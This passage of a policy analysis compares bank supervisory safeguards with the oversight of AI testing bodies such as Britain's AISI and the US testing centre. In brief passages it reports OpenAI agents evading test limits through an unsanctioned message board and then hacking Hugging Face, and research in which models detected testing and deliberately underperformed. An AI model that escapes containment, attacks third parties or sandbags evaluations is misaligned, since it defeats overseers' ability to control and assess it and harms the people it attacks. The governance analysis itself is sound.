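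*Fixing prompt corrective action* cites studies finding that banks that failed in the crisis had a higher average loss rate than banks that failed before the 1991 law. This doesn't prove that the law made things worse. Suppose ten weak banks of equal size would all fail without the law, five losing 10 cents per dollar of assets and five losing 20 cents, an average of 15. If the law pushes the first five to raise capital in time, only the other five fail. The average loss rate among failures rises to 20 cents, although total losses fall by a third. The crash in property prices would also have raised losses under any law.

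The same paper proposes a different trigger, which compares a bank's bad assets with the funds it has to cover them. It would act earlier, but it would also catch more banks that would have recovered, and those banks would lend less in the meantime.

A growth mandate could still influence supervision before a bank reaches a threshold. An examiner who lets a bank delay reporting its $50 million loss keeps the bank in the top category, and the OTS did something similar when it let IndyMac backdate new capital. Regulators also set most of the thresholds, since Congress fixed only the minimum for the lowest category. A fixed rule covers only the danger it measures, so capital thresholds did not trigger action at Silicon Valley Bank in time.

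### Who sets the budget?

A minister who can't dismiss a regulator may still be able to cut its budget. Governments often respond by funding the regulator through a levy on the industry, but this can make it depend on the firms it oversees. American supervisors, for example, were gentler with banks that paid them higher fees.

The design of the levy can reduce this problem. Suppose a supervisor costs £100 million a year and one bank pays £15 million of that. If each bank pays its own fee, the budget falls by £15 million when that bank moves to another supervisor. If the supervisor instead divides its total costs among the remaining banks, their bills rise and its budget stays the same. The levy also has to be compulsory, and banks must not be able to move to a more lenient supervisor.

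Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth left the source of funding out of their index, following the OECD's argument that it matters less than how governments decide and spend the budget. Their index therefore can't show whether levies work better than money voted by a legislature. The fee studies show one way levies go wrong, but nobody seems to have compared similar supervisors whose budgets were set by different people.

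A protected source of money is not enough if a president controls the person who requests it. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it funded the bureau through the Federal Reserve to shield it from annual budget fights. In February 2025 the bureau's new acting head, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

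Shielded budgets also weaken democratic control, since legislators who can't cut a regulator's money lose one of their few ways to punish waste. As a compromise, the legislature could set the budget for several years at a time. It could also fund growth work separately, so that managers could not move examiners to work on licensing targets unnoticed.

### Ranking the goals in law

Lawmakers can rank the goals in several ways, and small differences in wording can change what an official may choose. Suppose a supervisor has to decide how much cash small banks must keep to meet withdrawals. With no rule, five in 100 small banks would run out of cash in a severe panic. Staff have drafted three versions:

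- A full rule would cut this to one in 100.
- A trimmed rule would also cut it to about one in 100, with less certainty, and free £2 billion for lending.
- A light rule would cut it to two in 100 and free £6 billion.

| Legal wording | Full rule | Trimmed rule | Light rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote growth "subject to" the safety of banks | Right if officials doubt the trimmed rule | Right if they think it equally safe | Barred, unless two in 100 counts as safe |
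| Advance safety and, "so far as reasonably possible", growth too | Needs a good reason | The natural choice | Arguable, because it is safer than no rule |
| Advance safety and "have regard to" growth | Allowed, if officials considered growth | Allowed | Hard to justify |

Making growth "subject to" safety appears to protect safety most, but only if the law defines what counts as safe. Otherwise, officials can set the standard at two in 100 and then promote growth freely. "So far as reasonably possible" creates a stronger duty to pursue growth than "have regard to", but it can also weaken the safety goal. The British law governing the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) applies this phrase to both goals, so the PRA has to advance safety only so far as is reasonably possible.

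The word "advance" is also a problem, because even a weak rule advances safety compared with no rule. A stricter law would forbid officials to choose an option for the sake of growth if they expect another available option to be safer. It could also require them to treat an option as less safe when the evidence is unclear. In the example, that would rule out the trimmed rule until staff had better evidence.

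The evidence that ranking safety above growth works is poor. The laws governing Ireland's central bank and the US Atomic Energy Commission both put safety first, but neither ranking seems to have decided the most important cases. Canada's bank supervisor did well under a duty to have due regard to competition. Differences between these countries and industries probably explain more of these outcomes than the wording of the laws does.

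Courts are unlikely to correct the balance between growth and safety, because lawsuits tend to enforce the growth goal more than the safety goal. A bank that thinks a rule is too strict can sue at once and can afford lawyers, while depositors don't yet know which of them might lose money under a weak rule.

Ranking safety above growth in statute has few drawbacks. It adds some delay, because officials must compare each option's effect on safety before they can consider growth. It also helps officials who want to resist pressure by letting them cite the law.

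### Reasons, measures and reviews in public

Openness makes leniency visible to people who might object to it. *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, recommends stronger disclosure requirements and clearer mandates now that other safeguards are weaker. No study has yet compared similar safety bodies with and without disclosure requirements.

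The most useful disclosure would be what officials would have chosen on safety grounds alone. If the supervisor adopted the light rule, it would have to publish that it had accepted one more failure per 100 small banks in a panic in return for £6 billion of lending. A general statement that it had considered growth would not be enough. The PRA already reports each year on how its rules have advanced growth, so it could report any loss of safety in the same document.

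Decisions about individual banks are harder to publish, because news of a bad rating could start a run. The supervisor could give its reasons to auditors or a legislative committee in private and publish them several years later. Officials who know their reasons will become public might write less candidly and discuss more by telephone.

Measures of safety need to balance measures of speed, but an obvious one, the share of approved firms that later get into serious trouble, is slow to produce results. Suppose that 2 per cent of the firms a regulator approves get into serious trouble within three years, and that faster approvals raise this to 3 per cent. With a standard statistical test, the regulator would need about 3,800 approvals under each system to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At 100 approvals a year, that would take nearly 40 years. Re-rating a sample of approval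 files would give an answer much sooner, because every file gets a score but few firms get into trouble.

Independent reviews have a similar weakness if they begin only after a failure. The 1991 banking law requires an inspector general to investigate when a bank's failure costs the insurance fund a large sum, now more than $50 million. These reviews identify mistakes only at banks that failed, so a supervisor whose lenient decisions happened to turn out well would not face one. Reviewers can also lose their jobs. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once.

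### What survives a hostile minister?

Many of these safeguards assume that ministers want the safety goal to be met, or at least will not try hard to defeat it. They are less likely to work if ministers see the safety body as an obstacle.

| Safeguard, from best to least evidence | Evidence | If ministers are hostile | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second pair of eyes | Strong, from examiners who rotate between the same banks | Works if the second body answers to someone else | Duplicate inspections and divided blame |
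| Protected leaders | Fair, from comparisons across countries | Works where courts enforce it, which now excludes most US commissions | Voters have less control |
| Rules that force action | Mixed, because regulators obeyed but too late | Works until someone changes the thresholds | Some firms that would have recovered have to close |
| Protected budget | Limited, and mostly about the risks of fees | Works only if the body's head asks for the money | Legislators have less control of spending |
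| Ranked goals | Weak, from a few national cases | Stays in law but may change little | Slightly slower decisions |
| Openness | Almost none | Works if someone outside the government can publish | Staff time and less candid records |

A second body protects best against hostile ministers when it belongs to a different government. New York's attorney general didn't need federal permission to sue, and no single finance minister can replace the head of the ECB's supervision. The FDIC's power to object gives less protection, because the president appoints most of its board as well as the heads of the agencies it would check.

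Rules that require officials to act also protect the safety goal fairly well. If the law requires a bank to close, a minister can't ask an official to keep it open, although the minister can press for a lower threshold. AEI suggests that if officials lose protection from dismissal, legislators could partly replace it with rules that nobody may change for a fixed period. However, officials would also have to keep a bad rule until the period ends.

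How well a statute protects the safety goal depends on how easily a government can amend it. An American president needs Congress to repeal the 1991 banking law, and the Senate has often blocked such changes. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the law it wants within a year or so. British ministers who want to remove a safeguard will often succeed, but they have to do it in public.

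## How far does the record from banking apply to AI?

Bank supervisors' reasons for being lenient with banks also apply to the officials who test AI models, and some apply more strongly. Like bank supervisors, staff at an AI institute get more credit for visibly helping companies than for preventing disasters, and they depend on those companies for information. The methods for detecting leniency don't carry over to AI nearly as well. Economists could identify lenient bank examiners because thousands of banks were scored on one scale and some failed. AI institutes test only a few models a year from a few developers, without a common scale.

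### Is there anything like a capital ratio for AI?

A bank examiner can use a capital ratio to judge how much a bank could lose before its depositors were in danger, but AI evaluators have no such number. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for British MPs, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. If one evaluator calls a model's hacking ability "limited" and another would have called it "serious", neither can support the judgement with a figure like the capital ratio.

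Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, tries to fill the gap by borrowing from Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis. The proposal covers models that developers use inside their own companies, which often include the most capable versions and face few rules. It has three measures. Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a model could do if it stopped behaving as its developer intended:

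ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used in training, A is how far the model can act on its own, and R is how many users and other systems it can affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. Cumulative Red-Team Hours are the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. The Alignment Robustness Score measures how consistently the model keeps to its safety rules under pressure. A model with a high ECAR or a low robustness score would need stronger controls, such as isolation from networks, slower deployment or independent audits.

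These measures still leave room for leniency. If a model has a C of 100, an A of 0.8 and an R of 0.5, its ECAR is 40. An official who wanted the developer to move faster might argue for an A of 0.6 and an R of 0.3, which would lower the score to 18. Large German banks gained in a similar way from their own risk models until a more distant supervisor took over. Mehta accepts that ECAR is an estimate and would attach a margin of uncertainty to it.

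The autonomy score also depends on what other companies do. If a rival builds a more autonomous system, an older model's score falls even though the model is just as dangerous. Mehta thinks this suits a measure of risk across the whole industry. But a bank's capital doesn't become more adequate when another bank takes more risk.

Testing time also differs from capital because capital absorbs losses, while testing only reduces uncertainty about a model. Mehta cites research in which models recognised they were being tested and deliberately did worse. Bank managers can hide bad loans, but examining a loan doesn't change how it performs.

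The measure of testing hours could still expose one kind of leniency, which is accepting poor access to a model to stay on good terms with its developer. An hour of testing gets full weight if the tester can examine the model's internals, but a weight of only 0.2 if the tester can only send it questions. With those weights, which Mehta calls placeholders, 1,000 hours of question-and-answer testing count the same as 200 hours with full access. An institute that had accepted poor access would therefore have to explain a low total.

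### Why leniency might be more likely

Bank examiners can study hundreds of failures, while AI evaluators have had a few alarming incidents and no disaster on that scale. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents evaded the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The incident showed that containment can fail, but not whether an evaluator had been too generous, because evaluators don't rate developers' containment on a common scale. Better records may follow, since the White House's task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on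 Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

A few companies also hold much of the expertise, so governments draw on their people and their drafts. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law in June 2026, in the same week as the White House's order on advanced models and a bipartisan draft bill. In Britain, Onwurah said that Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's AI plan, had a clear conflict of interest because he had taken a senior role at Anthropic and intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds high-risk research. The studies of the revolving door found little sign that officials trade leniency for jobs, but they followed people who moved from one employer to another, so they provide little evidence about someone who works for both at once.

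Access is the biggest practical difference. The FDIC's examiners have a legal right to a bank's records, but Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, reported that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to AISI.

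*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the White House dropped the request after 17 days and concludes that AISI can no longer take early access for granted. Its staff now have two reasons for tact that are unrelated to a growth mandate, because either a developer or a foreign government can shut them out.

Rivalry between states gives AI officials a motive that bank supervisors rarely have. Supervisors who wanted London to beat New York were thinking of jobs and tax revenue, and under a law that put safety first, they at least knew which goal had priority. AI officials may also believe that their country will be in danger if a rival builds the most powerful systems first. They can then count speed as a form of safety, and a law that ranks safety above growth won't restrain them.

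*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) rejects three assumptions that this reasoning depends on: that a lead gained by dropping safeguards lasts, that safeguards slow developers down a lot, and that being ahead makes a country safer. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Clear rules can speed up investment by reducing uncertainty. Weaker safeguards also help anyone who wants to use AI for propaganda or biological weapons.

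The claim about investment has the weakest support, because much of the research behind it concerns environmental rules. The point about short leads is stronger, but a government that expects AI to speed up AI research may think a lead of a few months is decisive. It would still need to show that the safeguard it wants to drop causes a delay of months rather than days, since a week of testing before release would matter little in such a race.

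### Why leniency might be less likely

A lenient rating can let a bank go ahead with an expansion. AI developers don't need an evaluator's permission to go ahead with their plans, so they have less reason than banks to press for a lenient report, and evaluators have less to offer them.

This protection weakens as governments start to act on test results. Since July, the White House has been choosing which companies can use the newest American models, according to CNBC's sources in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*. If officials base that choice partly on a test, a mild finding could be very valuable to the developer.

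AI has few leading developers, which makes each one easier to watch. The Prudential Regulation Authority supervises around 1,500 firms, most of which never attract a journalist's attention. In October 2026 a single parliamentary session covered most of the leading Western AI developers, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). MPs heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain the safety concerns that led them to leave, and put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI and senior officials followed.

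Outsiders can also check some of an evaluator's work. A bank's loan files and CAMELS rating are confidential, but anyone with an account can test a released AI model and publish a contradictory result. They can't do this for models kept for internal use. Having few firms to oversee doesn't always help, either. Washington Mutual provided so much of its supervisor's income that the supervisor resisted downgrading it, and an AI institute that loses access to one leading developer loses a large part of what it studies.

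Public concern should make officials more careful as well. The blogger oliritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, mentions British polls in which support for regulating AI reaches 89 per cent. The blogger favours regulation, 89 per cent is the highest figure, and poll results depend on how the question is worded. Still, bank safety had no comparable public support before 2007. The experience of longer-established regulators suggests that concern will fade if a few years pass without a disaster.

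### The case for giving an AI body a growth role

People who want an AI body to support growth have four good arguments, although some of them don't require a growth mandate.

One argument for giving a safety body a growth duty is that people won't use AI they don't trust. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) estimates, from OECD figures, that AI could add up to £38 billion to British output each year and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The committee argues that Britain will get the full benefit only if people, businesses and public bodies trust the technology. Singapore's strict capital rules followed similar logic. But a safety body can earn that trust just by doing its safety work well. If it also has to encourage people to use AI, they have a reason to doubt it when it says AI is safe.

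Cooperation is a better argument for a formal role. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build a British industry of firms that test and verify AI systems. They say such firms already provide 12,500 jobs and add more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The government thinks the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. AISI already publishes Inspect, a free testing tool that several other national institutes use. It could also set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and a separate body, the UK Accreditation Service, could certify them.

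In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, this growth task and the safety task could help each other, because AISI would be promoting firms that make money by scrutinising AI companies, not the AI companies themselves. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that ministers would have to widen AISI's mandate, and warn against overstretching its technical staff. Testers may also compete to be undemanding, as some bank supervisors did, if developers choose and pay them. An institute responsible for the testing industry's success would be badly placed to criticise them for it.

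Growth tasks may also help a safety body avoid being abolished. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety in 2025, but the American testing centre survived with a new name and a list of tasks for helping industry. It still tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, so taking on the growth tasks may have been worth it. Nobody can tell whether the centre needed them to survive, since security agencies also wanted its tests.

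The last argument is that delay can itself be dangerous. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, and the company gave it to a few partners so that they could protect themselves. While defenders wait for such a model, attackers may find the same flaws. An evaluator should count that risk, and it can do so under a safety goal alone, as a nuclear regulator could count the deaths from burning coal.

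A British parliamentary report shows how hard it is to separate the case for promoting AI from concerns about regulatory capture. In it, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee urged the government to move away from a narrow view of AI safety and towards opportunity. According to SCL, a British society for technology law, the same report warned that the risk of capture was "real and growing".

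### When a weak rule is worse than none

A growth mandate tends to produce light rules. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which a light rule can be worse than none. One company develops a general-purpose AI model, a second adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, the finished product, or both.

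In a simple version, each company earns 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product and pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. The developer moves first.

| Rule | Safety the developer adds | Safety the adapter adds | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Product must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
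| Developer must reach 0.6 and product 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Without a rule, each company adds 0.5, because beyond that point extra safety costs more than it brings in. If the regulator requires 0.8 from the finished product only, the developer can stop spending on safety, because it knows the adapter will meet the requirement alone. The adapter still makes a small profit that way and would otherwise have nothing to sell. The product is then less safe than it would be without the rule. If the regulator sets firm minimums for both companies, safety rises and both earn more, because each can rely on the other's effort.

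The result depends on the strong assumptions that customers pay more for safer products, that both companies know each other's costs, and that the developer would spend something on safety even if no rule required it. The model also assumes that the regulator sets a numerical standard and enforces it perfectly, so nobody breaks the rules. It therefore covers the effects of weak rules but not of weak enforcement. Nobody has yet shown the effect in a real AI market.

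This is still a useful warning for Britain, because it oversees AI mainly through regulators of particular uses and has no law on the most advanced AI models. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) says that large developers are far too free to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. If a growth mandate makes regulators reluctant to regulate developers, and they compensate with modest rules on users, Britain could end up with the combination that backfires in the theoretical model.

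### Should the body that tests also regulate?

British politicians and campaigners disagree about whether AISI should become a regulator. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements. Britain has no legal power to see a model before release, no independent check on developers' safety claims, no compulsory incident reports and no power to halt a deployment. The committee wants a regulator separate from AISI, to protect the voluntary cooperation and skilled staff that AISI's work has relied on. It also wants ministers, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. The Financial Conduct Authority has repeatedly asked ministers for that kind of decision.

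The Tony Blair Institute's 2024 position paper, *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, gives the fullest argument for keeping AISI out of regulation. It proposes making AISI an independent technical body with its own statute. Like the National Physical Laboratory, AISI would have expertise but no power to punish. It would develop testing methods, promote common standards and support outside assessors. The institute argues that if AISI became a regulator, companies would cooperate with it less and it would no longer be a trusted source of advice. The institute accepts that Britain may eventually need a new regulator for the most advanced models, so its position is compatible with the committee's.

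ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding rules, wants to turn AISI into an independent regulator with power to enforce safety standards. A peer who was a minister in the last Conservative government rejected the idea of a single AI regulator in a June 2026 debate, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). The peer wanted existing regulators to apply principles for AI and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation.

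Testing and regulating are both safety tasks, so combining them doesn't create a dual mandate. The FDIC, for example, both examines banks and punishes them. The dispute over combining testing and regulation is about information. The Tony Blair Institute wants AISI to share what it learns with regulators so that they can hold developers to their commitments, but a company that expects this will be as guarded with AISI as with the regulator. A separate regulator would be no better informed than AISI, which learns only what companies choose to show it. A legal right of access would therefore matter more than which body can punish companies, although companies could still obey the law and be unhelpful.

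Even that right would have limits, because American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models. Britain could bar a company from selling a model to British customers, but it could not easily make an American company hand over an unreleased model against the White House's wishes.

A separate regulator would also need protection from a growth goal of its own. Ministers could bring it under the growth duty that already covers many British regulators, perhaps without much debate.

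The banking evidence counts against the Tony Blair Institute's view that there is a strong case for exploring industry contributions to the cost of safety testing. American bank supervisors were more lenient with the banks that paid them more, and the handful of leading AI developers would each provide a large share of the money. A compulsory levy that kept AISI's total budget fixed would reduce the risk of similar leniency.

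Ministers haven't chosen between these plans. An earlier response to MPs promised to put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told the business committee's chair in a September letter that the safety and security of the British people was the "overriding priority" and that every kind of intervention remained under consideration. The Tony Blair Institute had warned about this sort of delay. It says an earlier advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, was less effective because it never received the independence it was supposed to have.

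### Three AI bodies against the known safeguards

The table applies the six safeguards to the American testing centre (CAISSI, formerly CAISI), to AISI and to the regulator that three Congressional proposals would put in the Commerce Department. It lists the safeguards in order of the strength of the evidence for them.

| Safeguard | US testing centre | AISI | Proposed Commerce regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
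| Second pair of eyes | Partly; AISI tests some of the same developers' models | Partly; the US centre does too | Probably; stronger state laws would stay in force |
| Protected leaders | No | No | Cannot judge yet; courts might not allow it |
| Rules that force action | No; it has no powers | No; it has no powers | Cannot judge yet; the proposals differ |
| Protected budget | No | Partly; a multi-year allocation without legal protection | Cannot judge yet |
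| Ranked goals | No | No growth task to rank, but no statute either | Cannot judge yet |
| Openness | Partly; the evaluations it has recently announced cover Chinese models | Partly; it publishes research and has acknowledged losing access | Cannot judge yet |

The American centre has the least protection. Nobody has ranked its tasks by priority, and the commerce secretary can rewrite them. Mehta proposes that the centre help collect safety reports, but expects its "innovation-first" outlook to be an obstacle. Its best safeguard is a foreign institute that neither the secretary nor the president controls.

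The White House's September request was serious for that reason. If AISI sees a model only after the Americans have finished testing it, AISI can still disagree, but its warning may come after the important decisions. When both institutes test the same unreleased model separately, someone can compare their findings, much as economists compared state and federal bank examiners. The two institutes also work together, which improves their methods but makes their judgements less independent. Neither government has published enough paired results for an outsider to tell which institute is stricter.

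AISI has clearer goals but no law to protect them. In September the government made Jade Leung vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, which has a growth brief, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This means someone who knows the dangers is present when ministers discuss growth, but it also gives one of AISI's leaders a stake in the Taskforce's success. AISI's directors can still speak publicly, as they did at the end of November in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Outsiders can't see which tests AISI decided not to run, or whether moving to the Cabinet Office changed those decisions.

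The proposed Commerce regulator could be the strongest of the three or the most exposed to pressure. It would be the only one with power over developers, but its place in the Commerce Department would give it a growth mandate from the start. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably can't stop a president from dismissing the regulator's head. The surviving state laws would be the most reliable check on the regulator, because state officials don't answer to the president.

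Most of the MONITOR Act's other safeguards depend on wording that Congress hasn't settled. Under its approval rule, for example, a dangerous model would stay off the market even if the regulator was short of staff or deadlocked. But if a later amendment treated a model as approved when the regulator hadn't ruled within 30 days, a president who wanted faster releases could leave the regulator's testing posts empty without changing its written goals.
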